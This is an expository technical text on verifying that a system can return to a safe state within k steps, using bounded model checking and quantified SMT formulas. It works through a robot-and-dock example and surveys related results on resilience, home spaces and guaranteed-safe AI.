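# Checking that a system can return to safety within k steps, using bounded model checking and quantified SMT

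## What recoverability means and what the step bound changes

A system is recoverable if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of moves leads back to a state its designers count as safe. For a chip, this can mean always being able to return to its reset state, and for a drone, always having enough charge left to fly home. The idea belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove or refute statements about a mathematical model of a system rather than running the system.

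Checking the property exactly takes a lot of computation because it covers every reachable state and return paths of any length. Engineers often check a bounded property instead, whether the system can get back to safety within k steps from every reachable state. In bounded model checking, they combine copies of the model's transition rule, one per time step, into a single logical formula. They give the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. The bounded property is easier to check, but it differs from the original, and the check can pass a system that cannot always recover or fail one that can.

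### States, paths and AG EF G

A transition system has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition relation, which is the set of pairs (s, t) where the system can go from s to t in one step. A path is a sequence of states in which each consecutive pair belongs to that relation, and a state is reachable if a path leads to it from a starting state. The safe set, G, contains the states in which the system counts as recovered. A path may have zero steps, so a system already in G needs no steps to recover.

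Computation tree logic (CTL) has a short notation for recoverability. EF G is true at a state if some path (E) from that state reaches the safe set G at some future point (F). AG before a formula means that the formula holds on all paths (A) and at every point along them (G for "globally", unrelated to the safe set G). So AG EF G is true of a system if every reachable state has at least one path to the safe set. For the chip, G is the reset state. *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking* (2012) calls this property resetability, and Sade's *On-the-fly Model Checking with Guided Abstraction* (2021) calls it restartability. The formula requires only that a path back exists, not that the system ever takes it, so a chip can satisfy it even if nobody ever pulls its reset line.

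Many verification tools take their specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs of a system and cannot express recoverability. Mike Gordon gave a short proof of this in a lecture at Cambridge, using a system with two states. A condition P is false in the first state and true in the second. The system may stay in the first state or move to the second, where it then remains, so P is always reachable. Deleting the move from the first state to the second makes P unreachable from the first state, but every run of the reduced system is also a run of the original. An LTL formula is true of a system when every run of the system satisfies it, so any LTL formula true of the original is also true of the reduced system. Therefore, no LTL formula can mean "P is always reachable".

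When a system breaks a rule such as "the motor never overheats", one run is enough to demonstrate it. A violation of AG EF G is a reachable state from which no path leads to G. A single run can't show that no such path exists, which is why the formulas for recoverability contain "for all" as well as "there exists".

### Recovery regions and the two bounds

Step counts come in through a sequence of sets. Let pre(X) be the set of predecessors of X, meaning all states with at least one step into X. Then define

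R_0 = G

R_(j+1) = G ∪ pre(R_j)

R_j is the set of states from which the system can return to G in at most j steps, so R_0 is G itself. A state can return within j + 1 steps exactly when it is already in G or has a step to a state in R_j. The sets never shrink as j grows, and if R_(j+1) = R_j, all later sets are also equal to R_j, because the same rule produces each set from the one before it. Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, use this sequence and stopping test on systems whose states are graphs and whose steps rewrite parts of the graph.

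k-step recoverability means that every reachable state lies in R_k. The number k is the recovery horizon. Özkan and Würdemann's version of the property covers only the reachable states that satisfy some "bad" condition. If the bad states are all those outside G, the two versions agree, since states inside G are in R_0 anyway.

A solver working on a finite formula cannot check every reachable state of a large model, so the check is limited to states that the system can reach within n steps of the start, where n is the exploration depth. The bound k counts the steps from any of those states back to safety. With n = 100 and k = 5, the check tests whether every state that the system can reach in at most 100 steps is at most 5 steps from the safe set.

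### The robot model

A small model will serve as the running example. A robot is at distance d from its dock, where d is a whole number from 0 to 5, and has wear w, a whole number from 0 to 1000. It starts at the dock with no wear, in state (0, 0). The safe set G is every state with d = 0. Each step adds 1 to w until w gets to 1000, where it stops. In the same step the robot makes one of three moves:

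| Move | Possible when | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| stay | always | d |
| out | w < 1000 and d < 5 | d + 1 |
| back | w < 1000 | d − 1 (at the dock, still 0) |

Wear builds up whether or not the robot moves, and nothing reduces it. Once w is 1000, the robot can only stay where it is.

The recovery region R_1 contains the dock states and every state with d = 1 and w ≤ 999, since there the robot needs one move and has at least one left. At d = 2 it needs two moves, so w can be at most 998. In general, R_j consists of the dock states and all states with 1 ≤ d ≤ j and d + w ≤ 1000. The sequence stops growing at R_5.

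The model has 6 × 1001 = 6,006 states, and 15 of them lie outside R_5 because the robot is away from the dock with too little working life left to return. All 15 are reachable. For instance, the robot can sit at the dock for 999 steps and then move out, which leaves it at distance 1 with wear 1000. AG EF G is therefore false of the model.

### Does one k work for every state?

AG EF G sets no common limit on how many steps states may need to return, while k-step recoverability requires that every state can return within k steps. In a finite model, the two properties are equivalent if k is large enough.

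Suppose that a model has finitely many states and that AG EF G holds. For each reachable state s, let r(s) be the number of steps on a shortest path from s to G. Such a path exists because AG EF G holds. Since there are finitely many reachable states, r(s) has a largest value, k. Every reachable state is then in R_k, so the model is k-step recoverable. A shortest path never visits a state twice and stops when it reaches G, so k is at most the number of reachable states outside G.

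The converse holds because any return within k steps is a return. So a finite model is recoverable exactly when it is k-step recoverable for some k. The proof doesn't help much in finding a usable k, though. The robot model has 5,005 states outside G, but its recovery regions stop growing after five steps.

The equivalence can fail when a system has infinitely many states. For example, a counter might start at 0 and go up or down by 1 at each step, without limit in either direction, with G containing only the value 0. The counter can get back to 0 from any value c in |c| steps, so AG EF G holds. But for any k, the counter can reach k + 1, from which it needs k + 1 steps to return, so no single k works for every reachable state.

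Özkan and Würdemann distinguish two problems. In the "explicit" problem, k is given, and in the "bounded" problem, the task is to determine whether any such k exists. Both are undecidable for transition systems in general, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. This is because, when the safe set is empty, both problems amount to determining whether the system can ever reach a bad state, which is itself undecidable.

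They do find a class of infinite systems where both problems are solvable. The states need an ordering in which a larger state can match each step of a smaller one, and any state larger than a safe state must also be safe. Under these conditions the sequence R_0, R_1, R_2, ... stops growing even though the sets are infinite. Given a finite description of the reachable states, their algorithm returns the smallest k that works or establishes that none does. Their example is a supply chain with a production site, a warehouse and two stores. They show by hand that 17 steps are always enough to get the product back in stock everywhere after a purchase or a warehouse accident. The algorithm is meant to find the true minimum. The counter falls outside this class because 0 is safe and values further from 0 are not.

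### Two limits that err in opposite directions

In terms of sets, AG EF G means that every reachable state lies in the union of the recovery regions R_0, R_1, R_2 and so on. The bounded check tests whether every state reachable within n steps lies in R_k. Each of these bounded sets is a subset of the one it replaces, so limiting the reachable states to n steps can make the check easier to pass, while limiting the recovery regions to R_k can make it harder.

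Limiting n removes states from the left side, which makes the statement easier to satisfy, so the check can miss real violations. On the robot model with n = 900 and k = 5, it finds no violations, although the model has 15 reachable states from which the robot cannot return home (the nearest is 996 steps from the start). Limiting k removes states from the right side, which makes the statement harder to satisfy, so the check can report false violations of recoverability. With k = 3 and n = 4, it fails on the state (4, 4), which the robot reaches by moving out four times, even though the dock is four moves away and the robot has plenty of life left.

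A pass therefore does not prove AG EF G, nor does a failure refute it. This is worse than in ordinary bounded model checking, which typically checks that the system never enters some bad state. There, a depth limit can only hide violations, and any violation the solver finds is real. A failed recovery check does refute k-step recoverability, whatever the value of n. A pass shows that every state reachable from the start within n steps can return to G within k steps. Raising n can only turn a pass into a failure, while raising k can only have the opposite effect.

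People accept a check that rejects slower recoveries for three reasons. First, the deadline is sometimes part of the requirement. Özkan and Würdemann start from systems that cannot avoid errors altogether and so need to recover quickly. Under a three-move limit, a robot four moves from home fails that requirement. The failure is a false alarm only if the requirement was AG EF G, with no deadline. Second, a failed check gives the engineer a particular state and a path leading to it to examine. *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience* (2024), which covers planning systems that must cope with changes along the way, justifies its time bound on the grounds that automated experiments help designers find counterexamples. Third, a bounded check can take less computation.

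### What the exact question costs

When a model's states and steps are listed in full, AG EF G takes little computation to check. A checker computes the recovery regions until they stop growing, then compares them with the reachable states. But real models come as compact descriptions, and a circuit with 300 one-bit registers has 2^300 possible states. Complexity theory measures difficulty against the size of the description, and by that measure the exact question looks much harder.

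Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems*, studied such questions for "progressing" timed systems, in which only finitely many actions fit into a bounded stretch of time. Their example is a group of drones that must keep their photographs of certain places up to date and recharge at a base. They call a system recoverable if no run that has followed the rules so far can reach a point of no return, a state that is still acceptable but from which every infinite continuation breaks the rules. Unlike the definition used here, theirs does not require the system to return to a set G. Both definitions require that a good continuation exists from every state the system can reach.

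Kanovich and colleagues proved that their recoverability problem is PSPACE-complete for progressing systems when the size of each fact in a state is bounded. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. They do not define a time-bounded version of recoverability, because a point of no return only makes sense for infinite runs. Instead, they put a time bound on a related property, reliability, which is equivalent to recoverability for progressing systems when time is unlimited. Time-bounded reliability requires that every rule-keeping run of at most n time units can be extended to a rule-keeping run of exactly n.

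That problem is in Π₂ᵖ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that is contained in PSPACE. Problems in Π₂ᵖ have the form "for all x there exists y such that Q", where x and y are short and Q is quick to check. The time bound keeps the runs short. If a state consists of m facts, a run over n time units has at most (n + 1)m + n steps. This result is only an upper bound, and Kanovich and colleagues left the matching lower bound open. A k-step recovery check has the same form, "for all runs out, there exists a run onward", which suggests that the step bound lowers its complexity too.

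The step bound reduces complexity less when external changes can occur repeatedly. The problem in *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience*, with n external changes, is complete for level 2n + 1 of the hierarchy. Each additional change adds two alternations between "there exists" and "for all".

The exact question is harder still for Petri nets, a standard model of parallel processes. A Petri net's state is a list of non-negative whole numbers, and each action subtracts fixed amounts from the list and adds others, provided that no number would drop below zero. In *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and Its Ackermannian Complexity*, Jančar and Leroux (2022) call a set H a home-space for a set of starting states if every state reachable from them can reach H. This is the same property as AG EF H, and one of their examples is whether a system is always resettable. They proved that an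 algorithm can decide the question when both sets can be defined in arithmetic with only addition and comparison of whole numbers, and that the problem is Ackermann-complete. The resources needed in the worst case grow like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Plain reachability for Petri nets is also Ackermann-complete, so requiring a way back does not raise the complexity on this very coarse scale.

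Their proof relies on a "non-reachability core" for H, which is also useful for small models. This is a set C of states that cannot reach H, chosen so that every other state that cannot reach H can reach C. H then fails to be a home-space exactly when the system can reach C, so checking whether the system can always return to H reduces to checking whether it can reach C. In the robot model, the five states with w = 1000 and d from 1 to 5 form such a core for the dock, because a robot that can no longer reach the dock keeps wearing out, wherever it goes, until it is in one of them.

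### Where the property sits in guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want proofs of this general kind for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the robot example, the table of moves and the wear rule belong to the world model, k-step recoverability is the specification, and the solver is the verifier. The framework suits recoverability in some ways, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in temporal logic, want a backup system that can take over and bring the whole system to a safe state, and point out that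 finite time horizons make verification more tractable. But they also ask that the world model over-approximate the possible effects where feasible, which means including behaviour that may never happen. This is cautious for claims that nothing bad occurs on any path, but not for EF G, because a single transition that exists only in the model can supply a path to safety that the real system lacks. Sade's algorithm for CTL handles this problem by keeping two approximations of the transition relation, an over-approximation for claims about all paths and an under-approximation for claims that some path exists, and a world model for recoverability would need something similar.

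## Stating the property: safe set, trigger, step and who makes the moves

The sentence "the robot can always get back to its dock within five steps" is ambiguous. "Always" could cover every state or only the states right after a fault. "Get back" could mean touching the dock briefly or staying there, and a step could be a second or a manoeuvre. It is also unclear who is supposed to bring the robot back. An engineer has to settle these points before writing a formula, because the solver checks only the version it is given.

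### When the deadline starts

Özkan and Würdemann start the deadline only in states that satisfy their "bad" condition. With k given, their "explicit resilience problem" is whether the system satisfies the CTL formula

AG(BAD → EF≤k SAFE)

where EF≤k SAFE is short for "SAFE now, or after one step on some path, or after two, and so on up to k". SAFE plays the part of the safe set G. BAD is the trigger, meaning the states in which the deadline starts to run, and it need not be the opposite of SAFE.

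The trigger, BAD, can be defined in two ways. It can cover every error state, so that BAD means "not SAFE", or only the states that result directly from a disturbance by the environment, such as an accident in the warehouse. A system that can recover from every error state can also recover after every disturbance, but the converse is false. For example, suppose that after each disturbance a system has a step that leads straight back to safety, but also a "wrong" step that leads to a state with no path to safety. This system is 1-step resilient under the second definition even though it can get stuck permanently, because the unrecoverable state results from the system's own step and so doesn't count as BAD.

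If the system can get from every reachable error state to a state that the environment has just disturbed, then either some k works for both triggers or no k works for either. The system can recover from the disturbed state, so the smallest values of k differ by at most the number of steps needed to reach it. The supply chain meets this condition. However, the route back to safety may include another disturbance, and a designer may not want to call that a recovery.

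The robot model shows how much a narrow trigger can hide. Suppose a service light comes on when wear reaches 900, and the engineer writes

AG(w = 900 → EF≤5 G)

This is true of the model at every exploration depth. A robot with wear 900 has 100 moves left and is at most five moves from the dock. But the formula misses the 15 states from which the robot can never return, since they all have wear of at least 996. If the requirement is about getting home from anywhere, the trigger has to be d > 0:

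AG(d > 0 → EF≤5 G)

This version is correctly false. The narrow version is right only if the requirement is about what the robot can do when the light comes on.

A trigger can also be so narrow that it never occurs. If the engineer mistypes the first condition as w = 9000, the property holds trivially, since no state has that much wear. The newsletter Computer Things describes the same problem with a worker process that should always leave its "Retry" state. A model checker confirms the property, but it would also confirm it if the worker could never enter that state.

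The remedy is a second check, EF BAD, that the system can reach the trigger. *Proving Possibility Properties* (2016) recommends such checks as tests of the model rather than of the system. In a note on the paper, its author gives the example of a cash machine. The machine's builders don't need to specify that a customer can press a button, but a model of the machine and customer is wrong if the customer can't press it.

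### Touching the safe set or staying in it

k-step recoverability covers only the way back to G, and a system that reaches G for one step and must then leave again satisfies it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, include the stay in the definition. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured quantities such as a drone's height change over time. For a condition φ and time limits α and β, their resilience formula is

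(not φ) until[0, α] always[0, β) φ

The first half, recoverability, requires φ to become true again within time α. The second half, durability, requires φ to then stay true for at least time β. Chen and colleagues score a trajectory with the pair (α − t_rec, t_dur − β), where t_rec is the time until φ becomes true and t_dur is how long it then stays true. If a number is positive, the trajectory meets that requirement with that much time to spare, and if it is negative, the trajectory misses the requirement by that much.

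In one experiment, a simulated drone carries packages to two rooftops and should keep at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building. Its load makes it spiral on the way up, so it repeatedly comes too close. With α and β both set to 4 seconds, the episode measured from 8.4 seconds into the flight scores (−0.25, 5.8). The drone took 4.25 seconds to get clear, which was 0.25 seconds too long, and then stayed clear for 9.8 seconds, which was 5.8 seconds longer than required.

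The same flight also scores (4, −4) at 130 seconds, when the recording ends. The drone was at a safe distance then, but there was no recording left to show whether it stayed there. The drone's height limit of 120 metres gets the same worst score, although the drone never broke it. A bounded check has the same problem if its formula contains only the k steps of the return, so the engineer must add more steps to test whether the system stays safe.

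A looser formula would require only that a stay of length β begin within α. It would accept a drone that returned for an instant, left, then came back within α and stayed for β. Chen and colleagues count only the first return, so this drone fails. This matters for their scores because the looser formula doesn't determine which of several returns to measure.

A robot that can reach the dock can also remain there, since it can always choose to stay. But suppose the dock is so busy that a robot with any working life left must leave in the next step. The recovery regions are the same as in the original design, because they depend only on the moves that lead to the dock. Checking EF≤5 G therefore gives the same result for both designs from every state.

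The remedy is to shrink G to the states in which the system can stay. Start with G, remove every state that has no step to a state still in the set, and repeat until nothing changes. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, call the result the safety kernel. Writing K for it, the stronger property is

AG(BAD → EF≤k K)

In the original robot model, K equals G. In the busy-dock variant, K contains only the state (0, 1000), where the robot is at the dock and too worn to leave. The robot needs 1,000 steps to reach this state from the initial state, so the property fails in the initial state if the trigger covers it. If the system only has to stay in G for m steps, the engineer can repeat the removal m times instead of running it to the end. K then contains the states from which the system can spend m more steps in G.

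A stricter option, called closure in distributed computing, is that no step leaves the safe set. *Self-Stabilizing Construction of a Minimal Weakly ST-Reachable Directed Acyclic Graph* (2020) uses a definition of self-stabilization that combines closure with convergence, the requirement that every fair execution reaches the set from any configuration, reachable or not. Closure suits a network that should settle into correct operation, but not a robot whose safe set is its dock, because once docked the robot could never go back to work.

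The choice of G also affects how results combine. If the system can always return to G, then G is a home space in the sense of Jančar and Leroux. *Resilience and Home-Space for WSTS* (Finkel and Hilaire, 2024) treats home spaces together with resilience for well-structured systems, and *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) lists some of their basic properties. Any set that contains a home space is also a home space, so enlarging G never destroys recoverability. But the intersection of two home spaces may not be a home space, as Memmi shows with a graph of eight states. Checking separately that a robot can always get back to the dock and that it can always get back to a full battery therefore doesn't show that it can always return to a state where it is at the dock with a full battery. That needs a single check with G defined by both conditions.

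Memmi also gives a quick way to spot a G that is too small. A group of states is final if the system can move around within it but never leave. Every home space must contain at least one state from each final group that the system can reach. The robot model has six such groups, one for each distance at wear 1000, and the dock contains only one of them.

### What counts as one step

A model's steps can be actions, clock ticks or samples of a continuous motion, and the meaning of k depends on which it uses. The running example in the *Technical Report* is a researcher travelling to a conference. One rule, Tick, advances the clock by a minute. All other rules are instantaneous actions, such as boarding a flight. At 14:42 the traveller is at Frankfurt airport, and a two-hour flight to Dubrovnik leaves at 15:25. The model has to apply Tick 43 times before he can board, and another 120 times before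 he lands in Dubrovnik and can act again. The journey takes one action, 163 clock ticks or 164 rule applications. A limit of k = 100 allows it if k counts actions, but not if k counts ticks or rule applications.

If the property counts ticks and the model allows any number of instantaneous actions within one tick, "recovers within five minutes" might include a recovery that needs a million actions. The *Technical Report* rules this out by considering only progressing systems, as Kanovich and colleagues did. In a progressing system, each action must use only facts that are already available and must create at least one that becomes available later.

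Steps have a different meaning in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) counts only the jumps between modes as steps and sets a separate limit, M, on the time between jumps. A path with k jumps has k + 1 stretches of continuous motion, so it can last up to (k + 1)M.

The engineer chooses the sampling rate, which determines how many steps a time limit contains. Chen and colleagues sampled their drone every 0.05 seconds, so its 4-second limit is 80 steps. In a second experiment, where random displacements keep scattering 30 simulated birds, they sampled every 0.1 seconds, so 80 steps would be 8 seconds. They also treat each value as constant until the next sample, and therefore miss any violation that starts and ends between two samples.

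| One step is | k = 5 allows |
|---|---|
| one move of the robot | five moves and five units of wear |
| one action, with waiting not counted | five actions, however long the waits |
| one clock tick | five units of time, possibly with several actions in each |
| one jump between modes | up to 6M of time |
| one sample every 0.05 seconds | a quarter of a second |

Changing how the model divides behavior into transitions can alter the result, even if the robot behaves as before. Suppose the engineer splits each step of the robot into two transitions, one that moves it and one that adds the wear. A return from distance 5 can now take ten transitions, so a check with k = 5 fails in states where it used to pass. The requirement should therefore give the deadline in a physical unit, with the conversion to k written next to it.

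### Who makes the moves

The definitions so far use a single transition relation for two purposes. It determines which states the system can get into, and it determines which paths lead back. These are often different rules. The run rule covers everything that may happen in operation, including faults, disturbances and the habits of the control software. The recovery rule covers what can happen while someone or something is trying to get the system back to safety. With both, the property reads:

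for every BAD state that the run rule can reach, some sequence of at most k steps of the recovery rule leads to K.

Suppose the robot's control software drives it out to distance 5 and leaves it there. If the engineer uses this behaviour as both the run rule and the recovery rule, the check fails after one step, because the software never turns the robot around. If the engineer uses the table of free moves for both, the check finds all 15 stranded states, including ten that the robot never enters under this software. The right combination is the software as the run rule and the free moves as the recovery rule. The check then finds the five states the robot can enter but can't return from, which have distance 5 and wear from 996 to 1000.

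A recovery rule that is too permissive does more harm, because it hides failures. Memmi mentions that systems usually guarantee a return to their initial state through a reset function, which a modeller can represent as a transition from every reachable state to the initial one. If the recovery rule includes that transition and G contains the initial state, every system passes with k = 1. This result depends on the assumption that the reset works from every reachable state, which may be what the engineer wanted to check.

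The recovery rule must also include processes that nobody controls, such as wear, which continues while the robot drives home. If the engineer leaves wear out because it isn't one of the robot's moves, the check finds only the five failing states with wear 1000 and misses the other ten.

The *Technical Report* explicitly separates system rules, which cover the clock and the traveller's own actions, from update rules, which cover disruptions such as a 30-minute flight delay or a main event that starts an hour later. After a disruption, the traveller's new plan may use only system rules. Disruptions may occur only in the first a units of time, and the last b units are for recovery. The *Technical Report* argues that the requirement would be too strict without this limit, because many systems fail if an adversary can keep disturbing them.

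Özkan and Würdemann also distinguish system rules from environment rules, but they use the distinction to define the trigger. Their paths back to safety may contain both kinds of step, so a recovery can include a harmless disturbance. Their 17-step recovery for the supply chain has a warehouse accident in the middle. In another example, the system and the environment take turns, with the system trying to build two paths between two places and the environment deleting connections. They find that 13 steps are enough, counting the environment's turns, but the formula requires only that some choice of deletions lets the system finish. If the environment may choose the worst deletions instead, recovery becomes a game, and its formula has to alternate between "for all" and "there exists".

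Even with the right recovery rule, a system that has a path back to safety may not take it. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, compare two properties of networks that differ in this way. In a weakly stabilizing network, every configuration has at least one execution that leads to correct behaviour, while in a self-stabilizing network, every execution from every configuration does. They describe the scheduler, which decides which processes act next, as a friend in the first case and an adversary in the second.

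Their example is a network of identical processes that must choose one of themselves as leader. If four processes in a row start with the outer two in the same state and the inner two in the same state, and all four always act at the same moment, each pair stays matched forever and no leader emerges. No deterministic protocol can therefore guarantee a leader, but weakly stabilizing protocols exist because a different order of moves can break the symmetry.

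To conclude that a system will return to safety because it always can, we need a strong assumption, which *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) calls full fairness. Under this assumption, the system eventually reaches a goal if the goal is reachable from every reachable state. This is the strongest fairness assumption conceivable, because no realistic one can ensure that a system reaches the goal after entering a state from which the goal is unreachable. Full fairness sets no deadline, so it doesn't guarantee a return within k steps even when one is always possible.

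An engineer who needs the system to actually return can replace EF≤k with AF≤k, which requires every path to reach the safe set within k steps. The engineer can also put the real recovery controller into the recovery rule. If the controller is deterministic and nothing else can interfere, each state has only one path, so checking that some path returns is equivalent to checking that every path does. Devismes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for deterministic networks in which all processes that can act do so simultaneously.

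### Numbers that count something else

Related research uses the letter k and the word "resilience" with other meanings. Huang and colleagues call a system k-resilient if it can be controlled so that it survives up to k dense failures, recovers, and can then survive another k, indefinitely. Failures are dense when the next one arrives before the system has fully recovered. Their k doesn't limit the length of the recovery, so a 2-resilient system would still be 2-resilient if it needed a hundred more repair steps, provided no failure could occur during them.

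Their example of a 20-hour operation, with one failure every 10 hours on average and repairs that take 36 seconds, shows why it makes sense to count this way. A system that tolerates only one failure in total has a 59.4% chance of more failures than it can tolerate. If it tolerates one failure at a time and recovers in between, the chance is 0.2%, because a second failure would have to occur during the 36-second repair of the first. The result still depends on the repair time, and a reader who mistook k for that time would misread the guarantee.

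| Term | What the numbers count |
|---|---|
| k-step resilience (Özkan and Würdemann) | steps from a BAD state back to a SAFE one |
| k-resilience (Huang and colleagues) | failures before the system has recovered |
| k-stabilization (in the survey by Devismes and colleagues) | process memories that differ from a correct configuration |
| (n, a, b)-resilience (*Technical Report*) | n disruptions, a units of time in which they may occur, b further units for recovery |
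| (k, M)-bounded reachability (*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*) | k jumps from the start, each stretch between jumps lasting at most M |

In the last of these, k is the exploration depth. In the *Technical Report*, b is the number closest in meaning to the recovery horizon, and n is unrelated to depth.

### A checklist for reviewers

A complete statement for the robot would be: "From every state with d > 0 that the robot can reach by any choice of its three moves, it can get to the dock by its own moves in at most five steps and can then stay there. A step is one move and one unit of wear."

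1. Ask for a path from the start to a BAD state. If there is none, the property holds trivially.
2. Look for a reachable state that is neither BAD nor in G, and ask whether the system is allowed to get stuck there.
3. Pick a state in G and find a next step that stays in G. If the system only has to stay for a limited time, check that the formula has enough steps after the return.
4. If "safe" means several things at once, check that G requires all of them together.
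5. Convert k into seconds and into actions, and show both figures to whoever set the requirement.
6. For every move in the recovery rule, name the person or component that would make it. Remove moves that only a lucky disturbance could supply, and keep wear, discharge and anything else that continues during a recovery.
7. Check that the run rule includes faults and the behaviour of the actual control software.
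8. Replace "can return" with "will return" in the requirement. If its owner prefers that wording, EF is the wrong operator.
9. When a result comes from another paper or tool, look up what its k counts.

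## Unrolling the model into a quantified formula

Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced bounded model checking in 1999. They used a SAT solver, which works with true-or-false variables. An SMT solver also accepts numbers and bit-vectors (fixed-length rows of bits). The basic formula describes only a path into a bad state, so a recovery check has to add a second part describing the return to safety.

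### One copy of the transition rule per step

Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, T(s, t) that the system can go from s to t in one step, and B(s) that s is bad. A path of n steps into a bad state exists exactly when some values of s0, ..., sn satisfy

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ T(s1, s2) ∧ ... ∧ T(sn−1, sn) ∧ B(sn)

where ∧ means "and". The formula contains n copies of T, and a solution is a path that the engineer can replay.

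Seidl (2019), in *SAT-Based Bounded Model Checking*, applies this to two processes that share a resource and should never use it at the same time. Neither process is using it at the start. The formula for n = 1 has no solution, but for n = 2 the solver finds one in which the first process takes the resource and then the second takes it too. If n = 2 had given no solution either, the user would have tried n = 3.

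### Adding the way back

At depth n, the formula for a violation of k-step recoverability is:

there exist s0, ..., sn such that

I(s0) ∧ T(s0, s1) ∧ ... ∧ T(sn−1, sn) ∧ ¬G(sn)

and, for all t1, ..., tk,

[T(sn, t1) ∧ T(t1, t2) ∧ ... ∧ T(tk−1, tk)] → [¬G(t1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬G(tk)]

The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then". The first part describes a run that ends outside the safe set, and the second part requires that no continuation return to that set within k steps. If operation and recovery follow different rules, the run rule replaces T in the first part and the recovery rule does so in the second. A trigger adds BAD(sn) to the first part. If the system must also remain safe for m steps, the continuation needs k + m steps, and the conclusion becomes that no stretch of m + 1 consecutive states in G begins by step k.

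The first part of the formula joins the transition rule with "and" because the states s0, ..., sn must form a real path. The second part puts the rule in an "if" because "for all t1, ..., tk" covers every sequence of k states, and the formula must ignore sequences the system can't follow. *QBF Encoding of Temporal Properties and QBF-Based Verification* (Zhang, 2014) uses the same pattern for CTL in general, translating A to "for all" with an implication and E to "there exists" with a conjunction.

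An ordinary SAT or SMT query has no "for all", so the solver could choose t1, ..., tk itself. On the robot model with k = 3, it would report the state (1, 1) at depth 1, with a continuation in which the robot stays where it is three times. That shows only that the robot can avoid going home.

Without the quantifier, the engineer would have to write out a copy of the second part for every continuation. The robot has three moves, so there are 27 continuations for k = 3, 59,049 for k = 10 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20. If a move includes a real number, such as a steering angle, there are infinitely many. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) compared this kind of expansion with a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which applies "for all" and "there exists" to true-or-false variables, and found the quantified version more efficient.

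Some "for all" quantifiers in a bounded check only save space. Seidl also gives a shorter version of the ordinary formula, with a single copy of T, which requires T(x, x′) to hold for all x and x′ that are consecutive states of the path. Removing the quantifier gives back the n copies of T.

### Models driven by inputs

Many models are functions rather than relations. The next state is f(s, u), where s is the current state and u is an input such as a motor command. The engineer can then quantify over inputs and calculate the states:

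there exist s0 and u1, ..., un such that, for all v1, ..., vk,

I(s0) ∧ ¬G(t0) ∧ ¬G(t1) ∧ ... ∧ ¬G(tk)

where si = f(si−1, ui), t0 = sn and tj = f(tj−1, vj)

Only the k recovery inputs are under "for all", which leaves far fewer bits there than if the states were included. The robot's state takes 13 bits (3 for distance and 10 for wear), while a choice among three moves takes 2. The table also includes a circuit with 300 one-bit registers and 10 input wires.

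| Model and bounds | Quantifying over | "Exists" bits | "For all" bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, n = 4, k = 3 | states | 65 | 39 |
| Robot, n = 4, k = 3 | inputs | 21 | 6 |
| Circuit, n = 50, k = 20 | states | 15,300 | 6,000 |
| Circuit, n = 50, k = 20 | inputs | 800 | 200 |

For the robot, 39 bits have about 550 billion combinations and 6 bits have 64.

Some solvers accept only formulas in a restricted format, so the engineer may have to bring the intermediate states t1, ..., tk back as variables. There are two correct ways to do this. One puts them under "for all", with the equations tj = f(tj−1, vj) as the condition of an implication. The other puts them under a new, innermost "there exists", with the equations joined by "and". Both give the same answer because, from a given state, each input leads to exactly one next state. The second way adds a block of quantifiers, but the equations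 allow only one value for each new variable.

### The robot query for k = 3

The robot's moves as a function are:

f((d, w), u) = (d′, min(w + 1, 1000))

d′ = d + 1 if u = out, w < 1000 and d < 5

d′ = d − 1 if u = back, w < 1000 and d > 0

d′ = d in all other cases

An impossible move counts as staying. The robot may always stay, so this adds no new behaviour. Writing d(s) for the distance in state s, the query at depth n is:

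there exist u1, ..., un such that, for all v1, v2, v3,

d(sn) > 0 ∧ d(t1) > 0 ∧ d(t2) > 0 ∧ d(t3) > 0

with s0 = (0, 0). The engineer runs it for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it has a solution.

| n | Farthest state | Best attempt to return | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | already at the dock | no |
| 1 | (1, 1) | back, reaching (0, 2) | no |
| 2 | (2, 2) | back twice, reaching (0, 4) | no |
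| 3 | (3, 3) | back three times, reaching (0, 6) | no |
| 4 | (4, 4) | back three times, reaching (1, 7) | yes |

The first state the check reports is (4, 4). The only solution among the 81 sequences of four moves is to move out every time.

The solver's answer gives values for u1, ..., u4 but none for v1, v2 and v3, because the formula must hold for all 27 of their combinations. Replaying the four moves confirms that the robot can reach (4, 4), but not that it cannot get home from there in three. Correnson, Nießen and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic execution for refuting ∀∃ hyperproperties*, point out the same difficulty for any property of the form "for every run there exists another", since refuting one requires both a run and a proof that no suitable second run exists.

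### Dead ends

The recovery formula with the relation T has a flaw that does not affect the robot model. Its condition describes paths of exactly k steps. If a state has no path that long, no path meets the condition, so the "for all" is trivially true and the check reports a violation even if the state is one step from safety.

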